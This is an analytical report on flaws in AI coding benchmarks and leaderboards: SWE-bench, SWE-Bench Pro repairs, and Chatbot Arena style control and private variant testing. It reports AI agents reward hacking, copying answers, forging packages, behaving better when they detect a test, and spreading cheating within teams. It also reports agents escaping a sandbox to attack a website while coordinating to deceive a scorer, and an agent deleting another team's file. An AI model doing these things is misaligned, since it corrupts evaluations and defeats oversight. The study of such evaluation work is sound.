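The estimates are also imprecise. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the leading models mean little. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes them hard to train on. It pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some financial interest of its own.

The tracker's scenarios cover many kinds of cheating, including tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries, but they do not measure how often a model looks up benchmark answers. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low rate on the tracker is encouraging, but a maintainer would still need to test SWE-Bench Pro itself with the answers available.

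A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a set of environments designed to tempt it into cheating. It almost never cheated in most of them, and it cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment where it did cheat, adding a sentence that said this was a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

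The post describes a couple of days' work and calls its findings very tentative. The large drop comes from one added sentence in a single environment. If the effect is real, some of Fable 5.2's good behaviour on tests may not carry over to ordinary use. This would matter less for benchmark scores alone, because if a model doesn't cheat whenever it detects a benchmark, its score there would still not be inflated by cheating.

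METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly in its tests, because this meant that OpenAI's monitoring could catch it. But if later models showed much less bad behaviour, METR would wonder whether they had learned to avoid detection. It praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since penalising a model for admitting its plans might teach it to hide them. If Gui is right about the cause, it would be safer to remove the leaks from the training environments, so that copying never earns a reward.

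Agents that behave well alone may not do so in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. The habit also carried over to a new problem with no record of earlier work, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

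Developers now often run agents in teams, so a low cheating rate for one agent working alone is weak evidence that many agents sharing their work earned their benchmark score without cheating. The developer would have to check the team's runs too, or block every agent's access to the answers.

Training against cheating lowers a model's score on any benchmark that still leaks answers. If Cursor trained Composer never to look up a fix and changed nothing else, Composer's score on SWE-Bench Pro in the standard harness would probably fall from 74.7% towards 54.0%, while rivals that kept looking up fixes would keep their scores. But developers also have reasons to train against cheating that have nothing to do with leaderboards, because agents that cheat can do worse things than inflate a score. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox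 and attacked the benchmark-hosting website Hugging Face, while roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages about how to deceive the test's scorer.

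## Retire or repair: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

IQuestLab and Cursor published lower scores for their own models but left the benchmarks unchanged. In 2026, other organisations had to decide whether to keep using the benchmarks themselves. In February, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro instead. In June, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its ranking of coding agents because models could game it. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Scale released a repaired version in the autumn.

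When Scale repaired SWE-Bench Pro, it closed several shortcuts, yet the best model solves 99.4% of the repaired version. Scale also fixed many flaws that had made scores too low.

### Flaws that lower scores and flaws that raise them

The hidden tests for these tasks come from real software projects, whose programmers wrote them to check one particular change, so the tests can reject correct work. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation". That name isn't in the task description, so an agent that fixes the bug but picks another name fails. In a SWE-Bench Pro task reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space, but the hidden test required two.

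Other flaws give credit for work that the agent has not done. One Pro task asked for a new cache, but its tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that stored nothing could pass. Contamination and runtime leakage also raise scores. Only flaws of this kind are shortcuts, but a reported score contains the effects of both:

reported score = correct solutions + wrong solutions passed − correct solutions failed

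Datacurve, a start-up, tried to measure both errors in May 2026. It picked 30 Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the code worked. VentureBeat reported that Pro's tests had rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, a total of about a third of the runs. If both figures are shares of all runs, as that total suggests, the average score was about 15 points too low. The 8.5% probably leaves out copied fixes, because a copied fix is correct code. Datacurve was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had a reason to look for errors in Pro, but not to favor one kind of error over the other.

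The two kinds of flaw can also combine. A model that has memorized the original fix from its training data can reproduce the function name the tests expect. An overly strict test then passes that model and fails models that solve the problem independently.

### What OpenAI's first audit could find

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the dataset.

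To find out, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the code that the description left open.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

This comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not review the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Tasks whose tests check too little are easy to pass, so most of them would have been among those 362. The audit was therefore well suited to finding flaws that lower scores, but it would have missed most weak tests.

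OpenAI looked for contamination separately, after noticing signs of it in its own GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks.

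Every model on Zhang and colleagues' November list scored at least 93.4%, so each must have passed at least 49 of the 82 flawed tasks. If those tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6% without knowing the answers. The models may have benefited from contamination or runtime leakage, or the engineers may have been too quick to call some tasks unfair.

OpenAI concluded that higher SWE-bench Verified scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting them and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where its check had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

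### Two reasons for dropping Pro

Scale had built Pro to resist contamination. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, the public tasks come from projects with licences such as the GPL, which Scale expected to discourage companies from training on the code. But a licence doesn't stop an agent from looking up the code during the test.

Artificial Analysis published the first version of its coding index in May 2026, with a hard subset of Pro as one of its three tests. In June, it replaced this subset with DeepSWE, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis made the change because some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored history.

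The switch changed the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Codex, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 77. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on the Pro subset. If the three tests counted equally, as they do now, its 11-point rise means it scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on the Pro subset. Preventing other models from cheating cannot raise GPT-5.5's own score, so this gain must have come from the different tasks and grading. Because Artificial Analysis replaced the whole test to remove one flaw, the change in ranking does not show how much that flaw had mattered.

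OpenAI's objection in July was mostly the opposite. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI used an automated filter to check the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, which flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) judged broken. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34.1%) broken.

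Three of the four types of flaw in this audit mainly lower scores: overly strict tests, descriptions that leave out requirements, and misleading descriptions. The fourth, tests that check too little, raises them. The agent review found this flaw in 4.1% of the benchmark. Engineers chose it as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, more than a quarter of the tasks they considered broken.

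This audit was more balanced than the first because it also checked whether successful solutions were complete. It could still have missed many weak tests, since nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. A programmer who used Claude to audit 100 random Pro tasks in February had reported that tests often barely checked the required feature, and had warned against switching to Pro.

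### Do developers look harder for flaws that cost them points?

Model developers have more to gain from fixing benchmark flaws that lower their scores than flaws that raise them. The first audit fits this incentive, since OpenAI started from its own model's failures. The July retraction also came at a convenient time for OpenAI. A snapshot of LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, apparently from that summer, shows Anthropic models in the top three places, with 80.0%, 77.8% and 69.2%. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the same week that it told developers to stop relying on Pro.

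On the other hand, OpenAI disclosed that its own model had memorised answers, which a company interested only in its scores would have kept quiet. It was also giving up on a benchmark that it had created. Its main finding about Pro holds up. Datacurve, which had no model in the ranking and drew its tasks at random, also found far more correct solutions failing than wrong ones passing. Scale's repair later showed the same imbalance.

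But the disclosure did OpenAI little harm. OpenAI named two rivals' models along with its own, and published the disclosure while abandoning the benchmark, without giving a corrected score for GPT-5.2. Cursor took a bigger risk when it published a much lower score for Composer on a test that companies were still using.

The incentive probably affects where developers look first more than what they report. Examining failures also makes sense when models pass nearly all of a test, because the few remaining failures are quick to read. But an auditor who reads only failures can't learn how many passes were undeserved.

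### How Scale repaired Pro

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe the repair. They work at Scale AI and at Reflection AI, an AI developer. The work on the 731 public tasks went roughly as follows:

1. **First fixes.** The team repaired 40 task environments, some of which contained leaked test files. An automated audit then flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised them in batches until about 700 of the 731 passed the audit. The team also deleted the projects' later history and cut off the agents' network access.
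2. **Search for remaining flaws.** An AI agent compared every description with the tests and the original fix. Separately, four combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, and a language model judged whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. The two methods flagged 200 tasks.
3. **Decisions by engineers.** Twenty-three contracted engineers checked every flag, which took 404 hours. Their rule was that a description must state any behaviour that the tests check, but not how to program it. They never changed a test to agree with a description. If the tests themselves were at fault, the team discarded the task.
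4. **Blind re-implementation.** A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, wrote a solution from the edited description alone. The team kept the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests.
5. **Final review.** The team edited another 340 tasks. In 223 of these, it changed only the files used for grading.

Scale repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. The other 251 changed only through improvements to the shared grading software. The new version has 642 tasks.

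The engineers spent 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. At an assumed $100 an hour, their work would cost around $40,000, not counting the project team's time or the computing. Running a model on the new version costs much less. Claude models running in Anthropic's Claude Code software cost about $2.90 per task, or roughly $1,900 for all 642.

Scale closed the network after discovering that one leading model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, so it could have solved most of them without copying, as in Cursor's tests. The other 114 are 15.6% of the benchmark, which means copying raised its score by roughly 16 points, although it had copied on nearly half of all tasks. During a test, the agent's environment can now connect only to the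 model that runs it.

Closing the network led some agents to forge software packages that they needed but could not download. The old harness accepted the result because it graded the work in the environment the agent had used. The new harness saves the agent's changes to the project, applies them to a fresh copy and runs the tests there. The forgeries that Dan and colleagues describe passed in the agent's environment but failed in the fresh one. The new harness does not catch forgeries inside the project's own code, so the team checks for those separately.

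### Why scores on version 2 are so high

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on version 2 and on the Hard split, a set of 51 tasks that Scale chose because several families of models had failed them.

| Model | Version 2 | Hard split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 88.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9 | 58.8 |
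| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2 | 52.9 |

Most of the repairs helped honest agents. Dan and colleagues sorted the 480 tasks by the main flaw that they had fixed or that had led them to remove the task:

| Main flaw | Usual effect on scores | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description leaves out | Lowers | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | Lowers | 10 | 5 |
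| Fault in the grading software or environment | Lowers | 228 | 19 |
| Description gives away the solution | Raises | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | Raises | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Unclear | 15 | 6 |

That is 403 tasks with flaws that lower scores and 56 with flaws that raise them. The table leaves out the open network and the leftover history, which Scale fixed for every task at once. In one task, the tests required an agent to drop the ending ".app" from a program's name, but the description did not mention this and no agent had passed. After the description was corrected, all five systems the team checked solved the task. Of 27 such description fixes, 18 were on tasks that no earlier attempt had solved, and all the leading models now solve 15 of the 27. The old grading software had also failed 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 because the agents had edited a file that the hidden tests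 needed to change.

The models are also newer and better. When Dan and colleagues let Opus 5 use the network, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of runs, so closing the network probably lowered its score very little.

Some of the remaining score may be undeserved, because the tasks are older than the models and contamination is still possible. The repair also left weak tests in place. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that 23 of 100 sampled version 2 tasks would still accept a wrong fix. Scale's method partly explains this. The engineers could repair an unfair description by adding a sentence, but they did not write new tests, so they could only discard a task with weak tests, and only if somebody noticed the problem. Attempting every task and studying the failures doesn't reveal weak tests.

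### SWE-Bench Pro Verified

Another group repaired Pro at about the same time and named its version SWE-Bench Pro Verified. According to Dan and colleagues, this group blocked a list of code-hosting sites, hid the test files, and improved 102 tasks that public reports and outside audits, including OpenAI's, had identified as faulty. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and 15 of its failures became passes.

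Repeated runs of the same model always differ somewhat, but chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so the block seems to have caused most of the 186 lost passes. If the model attempted all 731 tasks, the net loss of 171 passes lowered its score by about 23 percentage points. This comes closer to measuring the inflation gap than anything in the version 2 results, which combine the effects of closing leaks and correcting unfair tasks.

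For most other purposes, Scale's version looks more reliable. Its team reviewed every task instead of starting from known complaints. Scale's version also lets the agent connect only to its own model, which makes it harder to reach a copy of the solution. A list of blocked sites can miss one. The other group checked its improved tasks by having models attempt them, but a model that remembers the original fix might pass even if the description is still inadequate. Scale's second engineer had to rely on the description. This comparison comes from Scale's own team, which has an interest in its version becoming the standard.

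### What Scale and Artificial Analysis had at stake

Scale had more to lose from retiring the benchmark than anyone else. As VentureBeat points out, it sells evaluation services to the same companies whose models it ranks. A repair keeps the benchmark's name in use, and a repair that raises scores is unlikely to annoy those customers. Scale was still frank about the damage. It changed or removed 66% of the tasks, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, though many of the changes were minor. Without the 223 tasks where only grading files changed, the figure is 35%, close to what OpenAI's engineers had found.

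Dan and colleagues argue that a test can be useful even when the best models solve nearly all of it. Buyers can use it to compare cheaper models, and developers can check that an update has not broken anything. These are good uses, but OpenAI had wanted Pro to measure progress at the frontier. Dan's team concedes that even the Hard split cannot separate the top four systems.

Artificial Analysis needs tests that separate the leading models and that readers trust. It did not own SWE-Bench Pro, so dropping it was fairly easy, and it has kept changing tests since. In October it replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, a test from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In November it moved to FrontierCode's second version. Agents can use the internet on this test, but they score zero if a program or an AI judge finds that they looked up the solution.

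Each replacement has an owner with its own interests. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the company's model SWE-2 fell from 50.0% on the previous version to 23.9% on the new one, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from 54.6% to 45.5%. These results suggest that Cognition did not design the new version to favor its own model. But as with CursorBench, the tasks are private, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

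Other publishers kept the older tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs Verified without network access and deletes the later history from each project, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch can prevent lookups this way without waiting for the maintainer, but the unfair tests and the contamination remain. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It tests all models in the same setup.

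### Comparing scores from before and after

Retiring a benchmark leaves its old scores uncorrected, with no way to tell which were too high and which too low. It also means that later results can't be compared directly with the old ones. GPT-5.5's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose 11 points in June without any change to the model, so a reader who compared a May score with a July one could have mistaken the effect of the new test for progress. Artificial Analysis numbers the versions of its index and publishes a list of changes, which helps careful readers avoid this mistake.

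A repaired benchmark keeps its name, which can make it harder to notice that old and new scores aren't comparable. The top score on Scale's page for the original Pro is 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1, and the top score on version 2 is 99.4%, for Claude Opus 5. None of the 11 systems in the version 2 results appears on the old page, so we can't tell from these tables how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from the repair. The old scores were not fully comparable with one another either, because some models had a limit of 50 steps and others 250, and some used different agent software.

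The type of repair determines how easily a maintainer can restore the comparison. If only the grading has changed, the maintainer can regrade the agents' saved work. Artificial Analysis did this in November for Terminal-Bench, another test in its index, when the maintainers improved the grading but kept the 66 tasks. If a task's description has changed, the old solutions were written for different instructions, and the model has to attempt the task again. Version 2 changed both the grading and the descriptions, and it also blocked network access, so an old model would need a complete new run.

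Scale could have made this easier by publishing scores for a few models on both versions. It had already run Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task while looking for flaws. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) similarly proposes that leaderboards publish a second score on any cleaner subset. For Pro, this would mean reporting results on both the original and the repaired tasks, so that readers would not mistake a higher score after the repair for an improvement in the model.

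## Chatbot Arena: style, length and private testing

Unlike SWE-Bench Pro, Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, could correct its old scores without running any model again. When its operator found that long and heavily formatted answers were winning, it changed the formula that turns votes into scores and applied it to existing votes. The operator did less to stop developers from inflating their scores by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best result.

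### From votes to a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Users keep asking new questions, and there is no answer key for a model to memorise or look up. The site opened in 2023 as an academic project, and its operator has since renamed it LMArena and then Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported more than 240,000 votes after several months in *Chatbot Arena*.

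Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The operator instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a score *R* and predicts the result of any pairing from the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25 and A should win 1 / (1 + 0.56) = 64% of the votes between them. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes at once, so two models can be compared even if no one has voted on them head-to-head.

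The leading models' ratings are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model in March 2026 won 58% of the time against the 20th. By the formula, that is a gap of about 56 points, so a cue worth even 20 points could move a model up several places.

### What voters reward

A voter can see at a glance that an answer is long and neatly laid out, but checking its facts takes work. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested deliberately flawed answers and found that judges rated those with factual errors more favourably than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

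Votes from several arenas show similar preferences. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared the results without knowing which was which. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found that in a French arena, each standard deviation of extra bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into about 53 to 47. Tone also seems to matter. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) reported that very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time on Chatbot Arena.

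Voters may still have had good reasons to prefer longer answers and lists. A longer answer may explain more, and a reader may learn more from a list than from a dense paragraph. Length is a shortcut only to the extent that it wins votes without improving the answer, and developers can't tell from votes alone whether a longer answer won because it was better or only because it was longer.

### Style control

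The operator published its repair on August 28, 2024, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The method, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain in detail, adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry regression:

log-odds(A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β is a model's strength (its score in different units). Each *z* compares the two answers on one feature: length in tokens (words or parts of words), headings, lists or bold text. Each γ measures how much that feature sways voters. For a feature with counts *f*, the comparison is

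z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

so that the same difference counts for more between short answers. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives *z* = 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The regression estimates the strengths and the style effects together. If a model wins mainly when its answers are longer, the length term takes much of the credit and the model's own score falls.

The table compares the style effects that the operator published in 2024 with those that Huang and colleagues estimated from two rounds of their own votes. All effects are per standard deviation of *z*.

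| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Length had by far the largest style effect on Chatbot Arena. Its coefficient of 0.249 multiplies the odds of winning by 1.28, so a model that gives longer answers would win 56% of the votes against an equally strong model. That advantage equals about 43 rating points, most of the gap between first and 20th place in 2026. The RSI Arena estimates come from far fewer votes and are much less certain, but they suggest that an arena should estimate style effects from its own votes.

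With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B moved up substantially. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

For about the first nine months, users saw the corrected ranking only if they selected it. According to Huang and colleagues, it has been the default since May 2025. The change applied to every model at once and required no new votes.

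One limit of the correction, as Li and colleagues point out, is that it relies on observational data rather than an experiment. If step-by-step reasoning makes a model's answer both longer and more accurate, the regression may attribute to length some votes that were due to the reasoning. Another limit is that the effect of style varies by setting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the operator returned its leaderboard for web-searching models to the ordinary formula in August 2025 while it studied how style affected those votes.

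Developers can still learn from the votes. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, each AI agent received the voting records for its own chatbot and had three more days to train it. One chatbot's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and it went from 207 points behind a reference model to 35 behind, even with style control. Its first answers may have been too short to be useful, or style control may have been too weak to correct for such a large change in length.

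Arena thinks style deserves some credit, because people want clear answers and a leaderboard of preferences should reflect that. It says it worries more about style that hides errors, and has added an optional ranking that tries to measure errors directly. Software extracts the checkable claims from a sample of answers, and AI search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The model with the more truthful claims on average wins that comparison, which counts for 25% of the combined ranking by default. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall heavily as this share increases, while OpenAI's GPT models rise or stay level. Across all models, truthfulness and popularity are only weakly related, so a developer that wants to top the ordinary leaderboard still has little reason to work on accuracy that voters don't notice.

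### The same repair for an AI judge

AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbots, had a similar problem, although it uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the test was easy to game. The baseline model's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when they told it to be brief and 64.3% when they told it to be wordy.

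The repair also adds a length term to a regression, then calculates the win rate as if both answers were equally long. The range of win rates shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%, so developers gained almost nothing by asking for wordier answers. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Even with that second result, the corrected scores could still contain style effects. The comparison came before the Arena's own style control, so the human votes still reflected people's preference for long answers. The better match suggests that length affected the AI judge's scores even more than it affected people's votes. But the maintainers could also use the match to defend their repair, by showing that the new scores agreed better with something users already trusted. Most repairs lack that kind of evidence.

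### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models. One of them, listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second on the Arena behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (Digital Watch, *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*). Users noticed that the public version of Maverick lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done well in the votes. Meta had submitted a different model to the Arena, one "optimized for conversationality", according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

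Meta had labelled the model experimental and told The Verge that it tries out many kinds of custom variants. The Arena's operator said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The operator published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, promised to update its rules and added the public version to the Arena. The Decoder reported that this version performed significantly worse, and other news outlets reported that it ranked 32nd.

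Later that month, Chen and colleagues added tone and emoji to the four style features in the regression. Experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped, and Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. The estimated effect of emoji was close to zero and slightly negative, so the cheerful tone probably won more votes than the emoji. Length still had by far the largest effect.

The main problem was that the score belonged to a model the public could not use, and no adjustment for style could have fixed that. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score listed before a model's full release to confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

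A developer can also use a system prompt (instructions that the model receives before each conversation) to change a model's style without retraining it. As late as April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose the system prompt used to test a public model. A prompt that asked for long, friendly answers could have raised the score without changing the answers customers got. The current policy no longer includes that permission.

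### Many private tests, one public score

About three weeks after the Llama 4 release, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested far more than one variant. Most of the team worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the Arena. They analysed about 2 million contests involving 243 models. In contests they collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private Meta variants, or 43 including those on the leaderboard for image questions. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and the academic labs had none.

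The operator gave each developer its private results, and the developer then decided what to release. Singh and colleagues argued that this inflates the public scores of developers that test many variants. To check, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the operator. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

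Private testing also gave developers more of the users' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

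LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so a gain there is not a gain in human votes. It also said that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It denied having a secret policy, and LMSYS (2024) had indeed published rules in March 2024 that let developers test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw. But LMArena also promised to "explicitly state" that developers could test several variants, so the earlier rules had evidently been unclear on this, the most important point.

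The two sides disagreed most about how many points a developer could gain. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and, elsewhere, about 50 points from testing 20. The operator objected that they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

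### How much the best of several scores is inflated

A simple calculation explains most of the disagreement. Suppose a developer submits several identical copies of a model, each copy faces opponents as strong as itself, and the developer publishes the highest-scoring one. After *n* votes without ties, chance gives each copy's score a standard error of about 347 / √*n* points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000. The table shows how far the published score will be above the model's true score on average.

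| Copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

The bottom right figure is close to the operator's 11 points. The 17-point difference between Cohere's identical copies is also about what chance would produce. So the operator was right that the copies' scores were statistically indistinguishable, but chance still ranked one several places higher.

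The larger figures arise because real variants are not identical. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 1,000 votes. The best result will be about 46 points above the variants' average. Roughly 35 of those points reflect a real advantage with Arena voters, and the other 11 are luck. A wider spread would make the gain larger, but nearly all of the increase would come from a real advantage with those voters.

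New votes gradually remove the effect of luck. If a lucky model keeps its first 1,000 votes and receives 2,000 more after release, the effect shrinks to about a third. The other 35 points remain. The operator considers them a benefit, since a good benchmark "should help people find the best model". This defence is fair if the developer releases the winning variant and Arena voters want the same things as other users. The released Llama 4 was not the winning variant, and the style effects give some reason to doubt that voters and other users want the same things. Even under the same rules, a small developer with only one candidate can't make the same gain.

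Selection inflates scores on ordinary benchmarks too. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 entries, where two models tied for first with 79.2%. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models again, and estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the leaders' score. The record had risen 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Their method covers only the models on the leaderboard, so it can't correct for variants that a developer tested but never published.

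### What Arena changed

In September 2025, the operator began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously, until enough people had voted on the public version. Its first proposal was less strict and would have applied the mark only if more than 10 variants had been tested in parallel. The operator also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had quietly stopped appearing in contests when only 47 were officially listed as retired. Arena now shows each model's rank alongside the range of ranks it could plausibly have.

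These changes mostly warn readers that a score may partly reflect luck. Singh and colleagues had asked for stronger rules that would require publishing every result, including those of private variants, and cap the number of variants a developer can test at once, for example at three. The current policy includes neither rule, and developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before testing is complete.

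Arena could at least exclude votes cast before a model's release. This would remove the luck that comes from choosing the best private result, but not the advantage of having had more variants to choose from. Arena did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 on.

### Making near-copies worthless

A developer can also try for a lucky score by publicly releasing several nearly identical models, each of which collects its own votes. Hays and colleagues, who call each copy a lottery ticket, proved that this helps under the standard ranking when a model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first.

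The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models. If voters rank two of them in the opposite order, both get the lower of the two scores. Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model whose true score is 1,300 and ranks copy A above copy B. By chance, one copy scores 1,310 and the other 1,290. If copy B has the higher score, both copies get 1,290.

- If A has the 1,310, the votes agree with the developer and both scores stand.
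- If B has the 1,310, the order is wrong and both copies get 1,290.

Under the present system, the developer's best score is 1,310 either way. Under the new one, it is 1,310 half the time and 1,290 the other half. The average is 1,300, the expected score of a single copy, so a second copy gives the developer no advantage. With more than two models and real votes, the protection is only approximate, but the most a developer can gain halves each time the number of votes per pair quadruples.

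An honest developer could lose points by misjudging its own models. If it ranked a new model above an older one and voters disagreed, the older model would be marked down too. In simulations, the system still made the overall ranking more accurate when developers made some mistakes.

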